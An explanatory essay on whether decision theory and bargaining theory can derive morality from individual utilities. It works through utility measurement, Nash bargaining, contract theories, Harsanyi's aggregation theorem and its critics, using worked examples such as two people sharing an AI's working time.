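# Can decision theory and bargaining theory derive morality from individual utilities?

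## What it would mean to derive morality from preferences

Several research programmes in philosophy and economics try to derive ethics from the theory of rational choice. They start with agents who each have their own preferences, and assume only that these agents choose rationally. From there they try to derive a way of dividing goods, a set of duties, or a ranking of outcomes that binds all the agents and that each has reason to accept. The same problem arises when someone has to choose one AI system's goals on behalf of many people who want different things.

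Deriving morality from preferences can look hopeless, since the usual point of morality is to override preference. In *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality*, David Gauthier (1979) gave the example of a greedy guest who takes the largest piece of cake. If someone complains that this is unfair, the guest can agree and reply that fairness was never the aim. Gauthier thought an answer existed, but he first rejected two easy ones: insisting that deep down the guest really prefers to consider the others, and redefining reason so that a rational person must count everybody's preferences equally. Both answers assume the morality they are meant to derive. Gauthier assumed only that a rational person tries to maximize expected utility, and wrote: "I neither need, nor will accept, any stronger premiss."

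### Measuring preferences

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that an agent prefers the option with the higher expected number, meaning the average of the possible outcomes' numbers, weighted by their probabilities. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such a function exists for any agent whose preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: the agent can rank any two options, or finds them equally good.
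- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B for the agent, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: adding the same chance of some third option to both A and B does not change which of them the agent prefers.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some gambles between A and C are better than B and others are worse.

Utility numbers come from a person's choices between gambles, so assigning them doesn't require measuring pleasure. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the method with fruit. In their example, a person likes bananas most and coconuts least, so these get utilities 1 and 0. The utility of a strawberry is the chance of a banana, with a coconut otherwise, that this person finds exactly as good as a strawberry for certain. If that chance is 50%, the strawberry has utility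 0.5. If an apple matches a 20% chance, the apple has utility 0.2. A coin toss between the strawberry and the apple is then as good to this person as a 35% chance of a banana (half of 50% plus half of 20%), so its utility is 0.35, the average of the two.

The choice of bananas and coconuts as the ends of the scale is arbitrary. Suppose the same person likes grapes even more, and finds a banana as good as an 80% chance of grapes with a coconut otherwise. On the old scale, grapes come out at 1/0.8, or 1.25. On a new scale that runs from coconuts at 0 to grapes at 1, the banana drops to 0.8 and the strawberry to 0.4, but the person would make the same choices. The mathematician John Nash (1950) gave the general rule in *The Bargaining Problem* that if a function *u* represents someone's preferences, so does any rescaling of it, *au* + *b*, where *a* is positive and *b* is any number. Gauthier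 (1983), in *The Incompleat Egoist*, compared utility with temperature, where the zero and the size of a degree are also arbitrary.

The comparison with temperature fails in one important respect. Anyone can work out how to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit by putting both thermometers in the same cup of water, but two people's utilities have no such common reference. Each person's scale comes from that person's choices alone, so Gauthier treated different people's scales as logically independent. Judging that one person gains more than another loses requires an interpersonal comparison, which preferences alone do not supply.

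### Ann, Bob and an AI's time

For example, suppose Ann and Bob can share the working time of one AI. Ann gets a share *x* and Bob gets the rest, 1 − *x*. Ann's utility is *x*, and Bob's is the square root of 1 − *x*. If they reach no agreement, the AI works for neither and both get utility 0.

These formulas describe attitudes to gambles. Ann finds half the AI's time exactly as good as a coin toss between all of it and none. Bob is more cautious and would accept a quarter of the time in place of the same coin toss, since the square root of 0.25 is 0.5. This doesn't imply that Bob needs the AI more or enjoys it more. Moving from an even split to one where Bob has three quarters lowers Ann's utility by 0.25 and raises Bob's by about 0.16, so Ann's loss looks larger than Bob's gain. But doubling all of Bob's numbers leaves his preferences unchanged and raises his gain to about 0.32, which looks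 larger than Ann's loss.

The feasible set contains every combination of utilities that the parties could jointly bring about. For Ann and Bob, it consists of all pairs of non-negative numbers (*a*, *b*) for which *a* + *b*² is at most 1. The disagreement point is the pair of utilities they get if they reach no agreement, here (0, 0). Nash reduced bargaining to these two ingredients. He set both utilities to zero at the point of no cooperation, which fixes the zero of each scale but leaves its unit free. Philosophers have since applied this model to social contracts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), the disagreement point can stand for the state of nature, that is, life without common rules, and the feasible set for the social contracts that people might adopt instead.

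The least controversial principle for choosing within a feasible set is the Pareto principle, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. If everyone finds one option at least as good as another, and someone finds it better, then it is better. The principle applies "ex ante" when the options are gambles whose outcomes are still unknown. In the example, it rules out wasteful divisions, because if the AI stands idle for a tenth of the time, Ann or Bob could have that tenth without making the other worse off. It also rules out coin tosses. Tossing a coin for all of the AI's time gives each an expected utility of 0.5, while an even split gives Ann the same 0.5 and Bob about 0.71.

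After that the principle has nothing more to offer, as a few of the remaining divisions show:

| Ann's share *x* | Ann's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Any move up or down the table helps one of them and hurts the other. Among fixed divisions, the Pareto principle therefore rules out only those that waste time. It permits every *x* from 0 to 1, including the two extremes where one person gets everything. Choosing among these divisions requires a further principle, such as the weighted sum of utilities in John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem or one of the competing bargaining solutions proposed by Nash and others.

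For two bargainers, this principle can be a prediction that rational people will not pass up gains that make no one worse off. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use it as a claim about what is morally better, which commits them to the view that the goodness of an outcome depends only on how good it is for individuals, and not, for example, on the interests of a state over and above those of its members. Most people will accept that view, but the theory of individual choice does not contain it.

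### Why agreement is not enough

Suppose that the parties do settle on an outcome. They may still have reason to break the agreement, and the standard model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit told it as a story about two soldiers who hold a mountain pass, each with a mortar, as the enemy advances. Each can stay or flee. If both stay, they stop the enemy but almost certainly suffer injuries. If both flee, the enemy overtakes and captures them. If only one stays, that soldier dies and the other escapes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives these utilities, with the first soldier's number first in each pair:

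| | Second soldier stays | Second soldier flees |
|---|---|---|
| **First soldier stays** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First soldier flees** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second soldier stays, the first gets 3 by fleeing and 2 by staying. If the second flees, the first gets 1 by fleeing and 0 by staying. The first soldier therefore does better by fleeing in either case. The same is true of the second, so both flee and each gets 1, when each could have had 2 if both had stayed. Rescaling either soldier's utilities doesn't change this result, because it doesn't depend on comparing one soldier's numbers with the other's. A promise to stay does not help by itself, since each soldier would still do better by breaking it.

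Gauthier's example in the 1979 article involves several factories that discharge waste into the air because that is the cheapest method for each. The pollution costs them more in total than clean disposal would, so an agreement to stop could benefit them all. But some factories hardly suffer from the smoke, or would pay a great deal for clean disposal, so the others would have to compensate them. Many schedules of compensation would leave every factory better off. Even after they agreed on one, each factory would do better if it kept polluting while the others complied. The factories therefore face both Ann and Bob's problem of choosing a division and the soldiers' problem of keeping to an agreement.

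### Two kinds of social contract

Philosophers who base morality on agreement disagree about the conditions under which the agreement should be made. Contractarians hold that moral rules are those that self-interested agents would agree to, given their actual interests and powers. This view descends from Thomas Hobbes, and Gauthier is its best-known modern defender. Contractualists hold that moral rules are those agreed to under conditions that are already fair or impartial. This view descends from Immanuel Kant, and its leading modern defenders are John Rawls and Thomas Scanlon. Rawls asked what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents, interests or place in society. In the example of the AI's time, a contractualist would ask what division a person would choose without knowing whether they would be Ann or Bob. A contractarian would ask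 what division Ann and Bob would agree to, knowing who they are and what they stand to lose.

Gauthier thought the veil of ignorance turned a strategic problem into an individual decision under uncertainty. Behind the veil everyone is in the same position, so nobody has anything to bargain with and a single representative person could make the choice alone. In real cooperation, each person's choice depends on what they expect the others to choose. Gauthier located morality in this strategic kind of choice, as the principles that rational people would use when they cooperate.

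The contractualist has to explain why the conditions of choice should be fair, and the explanation appeals to something outside the contract, such as respect for persons. The contractarian can do without that appeal, but then the stronger party may get more. Rawls described this result as "to each according to his threat advantage", a phrase that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* takes up. A contractarian who adds a moral rule to prevent this has to explain what the agreement still contributes.

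The formal version of the approach began with Richard Braithwaite's inaugural lecture at Cambridge on 2 December 1954, published as *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955). He was the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to a problem of ethics. His example was two neighbours, Luke and Matthew, in flats with thin walls. One plays classical piano and the other jazz trumpet, and both are free to play only during the same hour each day. Braithwaite wanted a fair division of the playing time that wasted as little satisfaction as possible.

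Braithwaite first needed each man's utilities for the four things that can happen in that hour. Luke gets 1 from playing alone, 1/2 from Matthew playing alone, 1/6 from silence and 0 when both play at once. Matthew gets 1 from playing alone, 2/9 from Luke playing alone, 1/9 when both play and 0 from silence. Both playing at once is thus the worst outcome for Luke but not for Matthew. Braithwaite took this outcome as the disagreement point, which gives Matthew a threat advantage, and he gets the larger share of the time under all three of the bargaining solutions most influential in this literature. Matthew gets more because he minds the noise less, and it is hard to see what that has to do with fairness.

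The lecture also faced the problem of comparing utilities. Braithwaite built on an arbitration scheme by Howard Raiffa that requires a common unit for the two men's scales. To set that unit, he assumed that Luke and Matthew gain equally when each switches from his most cautious strategy to an opposite, "counter-prudential" one while the neighbour stays cautious. He defended this assumption almost entirely by the geometry of a parabola. The philosopher Patrick Suppes (1958), reviewing *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, admired the lecture but doubted that two quarrelling musicians would care about geometrical symmetry. He wanted the unit to follow from simple principles that did not just postulate it. *The Calculus of Happiness* (1955), a review in The Spectator, had earlier objected that neither man could supply the data, because people cannot predict their own whims.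 Suppes's objection seems more serious, since it would hold even if both men knew their own preferences perfectly.

### Three tests

A method for getting from preferences to morality can fall short in three separate ways, and each gives a test.

- Uniqueness: does the method pick one outcome? The Pareto principle fails this test, since it leaves Ann and Bob with every possible division of the AI's time.
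- No outside morality: does the method reach its answer without moral premises brought in from elsewhere? Braithwaite's common unit is suspect on this count, and so is a veil of ignorance, unless somebody can show that rationality itself requires them.
- Compliance: does the method give each agent a reason to do its part when breaking the agreement would pay? In the prisoner's dilemma, the fact that both soldiers do better by staying is not yet such a reason.

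A method might pass all three and still give a result that few people would call moral. Gauthier described a planet with two islands. The Purple People live well and justly on one, while the Green People on the other have squandered their resources and are close to collapse. Only the Purples can reach the other island, and they could wipe out the Greens and take what remains without risking serious retaliation. If the Purples care only about their own interests, they have no reason to bargain. Gauthier held that exterminating the Greens would still be wrong, but admitted that he could not defend this without a further constraint on the starting position for bargaining. He concluded that rational choice could support one part of traditional morality, the fair division of the gains from cooperation, but that no similar argument would support the rest.

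## Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Utilitarians rank outcomes by the total amount of well-being in them. Jeremy Bentham told readers to add up the good and bad effects of an act on each person and take the balance. *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (Greaves, 2017) points out that neither Bentham nor John Stuart Mill explained why we should combine people's well-being by adding it. By the middle of the twentieth century, many economists had given up on the sum because they saw no way to measure and compare different people's well-being. The economist Abram Bergson proposed a more general "social welfare function", whose mathematical form each person could choose to fit their own ethical views.

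In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi argued that this choice is much more constrained than it looks. If individuals and society both rank gambles rationally, and society respects unanimous preferences, social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. According to Mongin and Pivato (2018), Harsanyi believed that this gave the utilitarianism of Bentham, Mill and Henry Sidgwick a modern foundation in preferences.

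### The premises and the conclusion

The theorem concerns a fixed group of people and all the gambles over some set of outcomes. It has three premises:

- Each person's ranking of the gambles meets the conditions of expected utility theory (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity).
- The social ranking, which orders the same gambles as better or worse overall, meets those conditions too.
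- The social ranking obeys the ex ante Pareto principle, which here also requires society to be indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone is.

Take any utility function *U* for the social ranking, and any utility functions *U*₁ to *U*ₙ for the *n* people. Then there are positive weights *a*₁ to *a*ₙ and a constant *b* such that

*U* = *a*₁*U*₁ + *a*₂*U*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*U*ₙ + *b*.

The constant makes no difference to the ranking. The signs of the weights depend on how much the Pareto premise demands, as Pivato explains in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. If society only has to be indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone is, the social ranking still follows a weighted sum, but some weights may be negative, so society could count one person's gain as a loss. Harsanyi used this premise in 1955, though a footnote suggested the stronger version. If society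 must also rank one gamble at least as high as another whenever everyone does, the weights are zero or positive. The full Pareto principle makes them all positive.

### A proof with fruit

Harsanyi's own proof relies on algebra that gives little sense of why the result holds. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that uses only fruit and coin tosses. In their example, Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so each person's utility scale runs from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. They then ask how good it is, morally, if Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry.

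Suppose that Ann finds an apple exactly as good as an 80% chance of a banana, with a coconut otherwise, and that Bob finds a strawberry as good as a 50% chance. Their utilities are then 0.8 and 0.5. The moral scale also needs two ends, so a coconut each gets 0 and a banana each gets 1. The Pareto principle guarantees that every other way of handing out the fruit lies between these two. Expected utility theory, applied to the moral ranking, then guarantees that the apple and the strawberry together have some number *x* on the moral scale. The proof finds *x* by comparing two coin tosses:

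| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Together** | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| **Apart** | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

Under either gamble, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Each is therefore indifferent between the gambles, so by the Pareto principle the gambles are equally good.

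Next, we value the two outcomes in the bottom row. In one, Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a coconut, the worst fruit for him. Ann is indifferent between her apple and an 80% chance of a banana, and Bob gets a coconut either way, so by the Pareto principle replacing the apple with that chance makes no moral difference. The moral ranking must assign some number to Ann having a banana while Bob has a coconut. If that number is 0.6, the original outcome is worth 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. By the same reasoning, if a banana for Bob and a coconut for Ann has moral utility 0.4, a strawberry for Bob and a coconut for Ann is worth 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2.

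The gamble in the bottom row is an even chance of 0.48 or 0.2, so its moral utility is 0.34. The gamble in the top row is an even chance of *x* or 0, so its moral utility is half of *x*. Since the two gambles are equally good, *x* is 0.68. This is 0.6 times Ann's utility plus 0.4 times Bob's. The same argument works for any other fruit and numbers, so moral utility is always the sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities with these weights.

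The 0.8 and the 0.5 came from expected utility theory for individuals. Expected utility theory for the moral ranking allowed the proof to multiply by probabilities and take averages. The Pareto principle connected the moral numbers to Ann's and Bob's own, and it also allowed the proof to consider what each person gets separately instead of what both get at the same time. The weights 0.6 and 0.4 were moral judgements about who should have the banana, which the proof took as given and did not derive from these premises.

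The argument also assumes that any fruit for Ann can go with any fruit for Bob. Harsanyi's original proof needed the same assumption but did not state it, as the philosopher Michael Resnik pointed out in 1983. Later authors proved the theorem without it, but then the weights may not be unique. They are unique, apart from a common factor, if for each person there are two gambles that differ in value only for that person.

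### Should society maximize expected utility?

A society is not a person, so it is fair to ask why its ranking should meet conditions designed for individual choice. Peitler and Schlag (2024) give a common answer in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, which is that a rule for combining the preferences of rational individuals should preserve their rationality. Harsanyi thought moral choices under risk had to be at least as rational as private ones.

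The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the independence condition is wrong for society, even if it is right for individuals. Diamond's example has one indivisible good and two people with equal claims to it. Segal, in *Randomization and Fairness*, makes the good a kidney and gives each person utility 1 for receiving it and 0 otherwise:

| | Kidney to the first person | Kidney to the second person | Toss a fair coin |
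|---|---|---|---|
| First person's expected utility | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second person's expected utility | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sum is the same in every column, so on Harsanyi's rule the coin toss is no better than giving the kidney to the first person. Many people, including some judges, think the toss is better because it gives both a fair chance. After a shipwreck in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial held that the victims should have been chosen by lot, since only that would have treated people with equal rights equally. Epstein and Segal (1992) discuss the case in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* and add that a lottery also leaves less room for corruption and prejudice.

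One reply to Diamond is that his preference for tossing a coin would mean that nobody ever gets the kidney. If tossing a coin is better than giving the kidney to the first person, then tossing again should still be better after the first person wins the toss. Fleurbaey's *Assessing risky social situations* (2010) traces this objection to several economists and philosophers, including Roger Myerson and John Broome. Epstein and Segal answer that the first toss changes the situation. Both people had equal claims before it, but afterwards the loser has had a fair chance, and a second toss would take something from the winner.

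They show with an example that this answer can be made precise. Two people share one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health is worth 10 to whoever gets it, one unit of money is worth 2, and two units are worth 3. Society multiplies the two people's expected utilities instead of adding them. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. After the toss, sticking to the plan gives the winner a utility of 12 and the loser 2, for a product of 24. Giving the loser both units of money results in utilities of 10 and 3, for a product of 30, so a society that recalculated from scratch at this point would abandon the plan. But if society keeps counting the utilities each person would have had had the toss gone the other way, the original plan still comes out best.

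Harsanyi also replied that even if chance makes an allocation fairer, nature has already provided the chance. He asked why an official lottery should be fairer than the "great biological lottery" that gives people their genes and circumstances. Nobody thinks that justice requires shuffling everyone's genes again after birth. Epstein and Segal agree, and say their view explains why: chance has already assigned the genes, so there is no reason to assign them by chance again. They think utilitarians have more trouble objecting to this kind of reshuffling. Suppose that organ transplants became free and safe. When someone's kidney failed, the state could make a randomly chosen healthy person swap kidneys with the patient. One person would still have a failed kidney, so the sum of utilities would be the same, and a utilitarian would have no reason to object.

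Epstein and Segal also studied how the theorem changes if society may prefer a fair lottery. They kept the Pareto principle and continuity but replaced independence with two other conditions. Under the first, which is weaker than independence, if two options are equally good for society, a one-third chance of one and a two-thirds chance of the other is as good as the reverse, and likewise for other odds. Under the second, which is incompatible with independence, if two options are equally good for society but people disagree about which is better, a fair coin toss between them is better than either. Society must then rank options by a quadratic formula, which can contain squares of utilities and products of two people's utilities. One such formula is the product of the two utilities in the kidney case, which is 0 if either person receives the kidney outright and 0.25 for the coin toss. This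 formula creates a new difficulty, because adding a constant to someone's utility can change which product is largest, and preferences alone do not determine where each person's zero should be.

Another way to accommodate Diamond's objection is to describe the outcomes differently. Receiving a kidney after a fair coin toss might count as a different outcome from receiving it through favouritism. *Social welfare functions and fairness* (Karni 1996) shows that a Harsanyi-style sum can then favour the coin toss, to the extent that the members of society care about fair procedures. This keeps Harsanyi's sum, but people who don't care how society distributes kidneys would have no claim to a fair procedure.

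Epstein and Segal's example makes it hard to call Diamond's view irrational, because it shows that someone can prefer fair lotteries while keeping to plans and respecting unanimous preferences. Requiring society's preferences to satisfy expected utility theory is therefore a moral assumption, roughly that only final results matter and not how people came by them.

### Compromises and mergers

The same feature of the theorem affects how things are divided. A weighted sum never ranks a gamble above its best possible outcome, because the gamble's value is an average of the outcomes' values. If each person's utility is linear in their share, a compromise between two people likewise never ranks above the better of the two extremes, in which one person gets everything. Suppose that in the example of sharing an AI's time, Bob were as relaxed about risk as Ann, so that Ann's utility was her share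 *x* and Bob's was 1 − *x*. If Ann's weight were even slightly larger, the best division would give her all the time, and if Bob's were slightly larger, he would get it all. With equal weights, every division would be equally good.

A utilitarian can reply that most goods have diminishing returns. A person's tenth hour of an AI's time, for example, usually matters less than the first, and the sum then favours sharing. In the original example, Bob's utility is the square root of 1 − *x*, so some weights favour a compromise. But the compromise comes from the shape of Bob's utility function, and the theorem gives neither person a claim to a share.

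This matters if agents have to agree to the arrangement. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, a post to an online mailing list about future technology, Dai (2008) imagined two AIs that might merge into one. One AI gets utility 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. The other has the same goal for staples. At most one of them can succeed, and both could fail, for instance by fighting a destructive war or by converting half the universe each. So they have reason to cooperate, and an obvious way is to build a new AI that maximizes the sum of their utilities.

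Suppose the new AI could pursue only one goal, and would have a 90% chance of reaching the paperclip goal or an 89% chance of reaching the staple goal. It would make paperclips. The staple AI can foresee this and would refuse to merge. Both might accept an AI that tossed a coin between the goals, which would give each original AI a chance of about 45%. But an AI that maximized the sum would not toss the coin, because 90% is more than the average of 90% and 89%. Dai concluded that two rational agents may be unable to agree on a rational successor, but able to agree on one that is irrational under standard decision theory.

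The AIs could get around this by tossing the coin before building anything, and then building an AI that cared only about the winner's goal. They could also give the staple goal slightly more weight, so that the two plans were exactly tied and the new AI could settle the tie by a coin toss. But the tie would break as soon as new information changed the chances, and even with a perfect tie the new AI would have no reason to prefer the toss. More fundamentally, Harsanyi's premises include nothing about what each party could get alone, so a ranking can satisfy all of them and still put first an outcome that one party would never agree to. Anyone who wants to base morality on agreement therefore has to supplement the theorem or replace it.

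### Fair prospects and unequal outcomes

The Pareto premise concerns gambles, and people who all like a gamble beforehand may end up with very different results. This is a reason to question the premise, even though it looks much safer than expected utility for society because it seems odd to reject what everyone prefers. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, discuss choices between a policy with somewhat higher expected value for each person and a policy that is much better for those who end up worst off. One of their examples is the US Preventive Services Task Force's 2009 decision about mammograms.

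A simpler case shows the conflict. Suppose that two people can either have 4 units of well-being each for certain or toss a coin that gives one of them 10 and the other 0. If both care only about their own expected well-being, both prefer the toss, which gives each an expected 5. The ex ante Pareto principle then implies that the toss is better. But suppose that you care about equality and would rather see both people at 4 than one at 10 and the other at 0. You know that one of them will end up with nothing if they toss the coin, though not which one. Whichever way the coin would land, you would choose the equal outcome if you knew the result. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that you should therefore choose it even without knowing the result.

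The proof with fruit depends on rejecting this argument. It treats a gamble in which Ann and Bob either both do well or both do badly as equal in value to a gamble in which one does well and the other does badly. Someone who cares about how equal the results are will prefer the first gamble, even though each person's chances are the same in both.

Harsanyi's defenders can ask for whose sake society should refuse the toss, since both people want it and each has a better prospect with it than without it. The answer has to be for the sake of whoever loses. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* questions whether the principle is fully defined in such cases. It argues that whether a gamble is better for everyone can depend on how we pick people out. The toss is a good prospect for Ann and for Bob, but a terrible one for "the person who will lose", who is one of them.

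This objection is hard to combine with Diamond's, because the two support different replacements for Harsanyi's rule. Diamond thought that a fair chance makes an unequal result more acceptable. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve are concerned with the result itself, and a kidney patient who loses a fair toss is no healthier than one who never had a chance. The theorem fails for separate reasons when people want a gamble only because they disagree about the odds.

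### Do these utilities measure well-being?

The economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s and 1980s that Harsanyi's conclusion isn't utilitarianism even if all the premises are true, and John Weymark developed the argument in 1991. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, but Harsanyi's theorem adds up numbers that represent how people rank gambles, and the premises don't imply that these numbers measure well-being. Sen called the result "primarily a representation theorem".

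Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the gap with a case in which well-being is measurable and everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being. If two people have 5 units of well-being each, the total is 10, the same as if one has 10 and the other has none, so a utilitarian finds the two outcomes equally good. But the utilities add up to about 4.47 in the equal outcome and 3.16 in the unequal one, so Harsanyi's rule with equal weights favours the equal outcome. In this case the rule is a form of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is.

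Bob's square root in the example of the AI's time could therefore mean that each extra hour does Bob less good than the last. It could also mean that each extra hour does Bob just as much good as the last, but Bob is cautious about gambling with well-being. Bob's choices between gambles would be the same in both cases, and so would Harsanyi's rule.

Weymark also argued that even adding utilities is partly a matter of convention. We could replace everyone's utility for each gamble with its square. If the original numbers are not negative, squaring keeps every gamble in the same order, although a gamble's number is no longer the average of its outcomes' numbers. Society's rule would then add the square roots of the new numbers, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

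Harsanyi could close the gap by adding what Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one gamble is at least as good for a person as another if and only if its expected well-being is at least as high. Utility would then be a rescaling of well-being, and the theorem would lead to a weighted form of utilitarianism. But the hypothesis is hard to believe at first sight, because it implies that a coin toss between doubling your well-being and losing all of it is just as good for you as keeping what you have. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect argument for it. If well-being is comparable between people, and it makes no moral difference who has which level, then Harsanyi's premises imply that everyone's utility depends on well-being in the same way. Everyone must therefore have the same attitude to risks with well-being, and neutrality might seem the natural one to share. That is a weak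 reason to accept the hypothesis, since the shared attitude could just as well be cautious.

Broome and Greaves answer Sen differently, by doubting that well-being has a scale of its own. Greaves compares it to the size of a box. We can often tell which of two boxes is bigger, but "twice the size" could mean twice the height or twice the volume. Similarly, we may know that one life is better than another without there being any fact about how much better. Broome suggests that we can then use people's rankings of gambles to define amounts of well-being. Greaves calls the dispute with Sen "a semantic storm in a teacup". She argues that when the early utilitarians wrote about amounts of happiness or well-being, they were not referring to any one scale, and that Harsanyi chose a reasonable way to make their words precise.

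Other ways of making well-being precise can give different answers. Health economists sometimes ask how many years in one state of health are worth one year in a better state. That method assumes that well-being adds up over time, so it rules out later years adding less to a life than earlier ones. Another method counts the smallest differences in pleasure that a person can notice, but it implies that more sensitive people gain more from the same improvement. Using gambles is no more arbitrary than these methods. But if utility is all we mean by well-being, we can no longer state the disagreement between utilitarians and prioritarians in the usual way, because prioritarians need a measure of well-being that is separate from its moral value.

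Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, accept Sen's demand for an independent measure and try to meet it. They imagine an old-fashioned utilitarian who already has a scale of well-being for each person and ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being. They assume this utilitarian can extend the ranking to gambles in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises. The theorem then implies that the ranking follows a weighted sum of the utilities that represent people's choices between gambles. Fleurbaey and Mongin proved that, given enough variety in the outcomes, this weighted sum can rank riskless outcomes the same way as total well-being only if each person's utility is a rescaling of their well-being. Anyone else who accepts Harsanyi's premises must then also rank outcomes by a weighted sum of well-being.

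The old-fashioned utilitarian finds well-being levels of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5) equally good. If people's utilities really were the square roots of their well-being, a weighted sum of those utilities would be the same for the first two only if both people had the same weight. But the sum would then be higher for (5, 5), so this utilitarian could not satisfy Harsanyi's premises.

A follower of Sen can accept the proof and conclude that traditional utilitarians should reject the premises. Those utilitarians would then sometimes impose a gamble on people who all reject it. Suppose two people can each have 5 units of well-being for certain, or they can toss a single coin that gives them both 11 or both nothing. A utilitarian who maximizes expected total well-being picks the toss, since its expected total is 11 rather than 10. But if each person's utility is the square root of their well-being,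 both prefer the certain 5, which gives each a utility of about 2.24, while the toss gives each an expected utility of about 1.66. I think the dispute is really about whether to keep an independent scale of well-being and sometimes overrule everyone, or to respect people's attitudes to risk and let those attitudes determine what gets added.

### When society almost respects unanimity

Real institutions do not follow the Pareto principle perfectly, so the theorem would be of little practical use if tiny violations could lead to a completely different kind of rule. Nascimento (2026) proved in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that they can't. Suppose that whenever everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, society's utility for it is lower by at most some small amount ε. Then some weighted sum of individual utilities, with no negative weights, is always within ε/2 of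 society's utility. The converse also holds, so the size of the violations determines exactly how close to a weighted sum we can be sure of getting.

For example, suppose there are three outcomes. One person prefers the first and is indifferent between the other two. A second person has the opposite preferences, with utilities of 0, 1 and 1. Society assigns the outcomes utilities of 0, 0.9 and 1. It prefers the third to the second although both people are indifferent between them, so it violates the Pareto principle by 0.1. Multiplying the second person's utilities by 0.9 and adding 0.05 gives 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95, which are each within 0.05 of society's utilities, or half the violation. If society instead gave the second outcome a utility of 0, the violation would be as large as society's whole scale, and no weighted sum would be a useful approximation.

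Someone who cares mildly about equal outcomes, and violates the Pareto principle only slightly, will therefore still be close to maximizing a weighted sum. But the result still assumes that society maximizes expected utility, which is the premise Diamond objected to, so it does not answer him.

### The missing weights

Harsanyi's theorem narrows the possible social rankings to weighted sums, but Peitler and Schlag note that fixing the weights takes further premises. Harsanyi compared this with choice under uncertainty, where a rational person must act as if they assigned probabilities to events, even when the evidence is too weak to determine those probabilities. He thought that someone who judges rationally and impartially must likewise act as if they compared different people's gains. But two people who accept every premise of the theorem can use different weights, just as rational people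 can start with different probabilities.

In the example of the AI's time, let Ann's weight be 1 and Bob's be *k*. The rule then maximizes *x* + *k*√(1 − *x*), which gives Ann a share of 1 − *k*²/4 as long as *k* is no more than 2. Ann gets three quarters of the time if *k* is 1, half if *k* is about 1.41, and none if *k* is 2. Positive weights can produce every division except the one that gives Ann all the time, which would require *k* to be zero, but a small enough *k* brings her share as close to that as we like.

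## How much weight each person's utility gets

If everyone's utility gets a weight of 1, the result still depends on the scale chosen for each person's utility. With Ann's and Bob's utilities as the example states them, equal weights give Ann three quarters of the AI's time. Doubling Bob's numbers leaves his preferences unchanged but has the same effect on the sum as doubling his weight, and Ann then gets nothing.

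"Equal weights" therefore means nothing until the scale of each person's utility function is fixed. A rule for fixing the scales is called a normalisation. Adding a constant to a person's utilities does not affect the ranking, so with two people only the ratio of their units matters. We can therefore describe any normalisation by leaving Ann's utilities unchanged and multiplying Bob's original utilities by a number *k*. Ann's share is then 1 − *k*²/4, as in the previous section.

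### Equal ranges

Range normalisation sets each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1. Ann's and Bob's original numbers already run from 0 to 1, so *k* is 1 and Ann gets 0.75. Economists call adding utilities on these scales "relative utilitarianism".

In *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999), Dhillon and Mertens derived this rule by weakening the axioms of an impossibility theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950. Arrow showed that no method of combining individual rankings can meet five demands at once. The social ranking must be complete and transitive, it must respect unanimous preferences, and no individual may dictate it. The fifth demand, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that a choice between the available options must not depend on how people feel about unavailable ones.

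Peitler and Schlag argue against the fifth demand with an example from the economist David Pearce. Under *x*, four children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth dies of a painful illness. Under *y*, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. The children's rankings of *x* and *y* show only that four prefer *x* and one prefers *y*. To learn that the fifth child has far more at stake, we need to know how the children rank other options, such as one in which the first child dies and the others keep all their toys. On a scale that includes dying, one extra toy makes very little difference. Dhillon and Mertens likewise held that evidence about the strength of a preference must come from comparisons with other alternatives. Their main change to Arrow's axioms was to let social preferences respond to how strongly people prefer things, and relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies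 the revised axioms.

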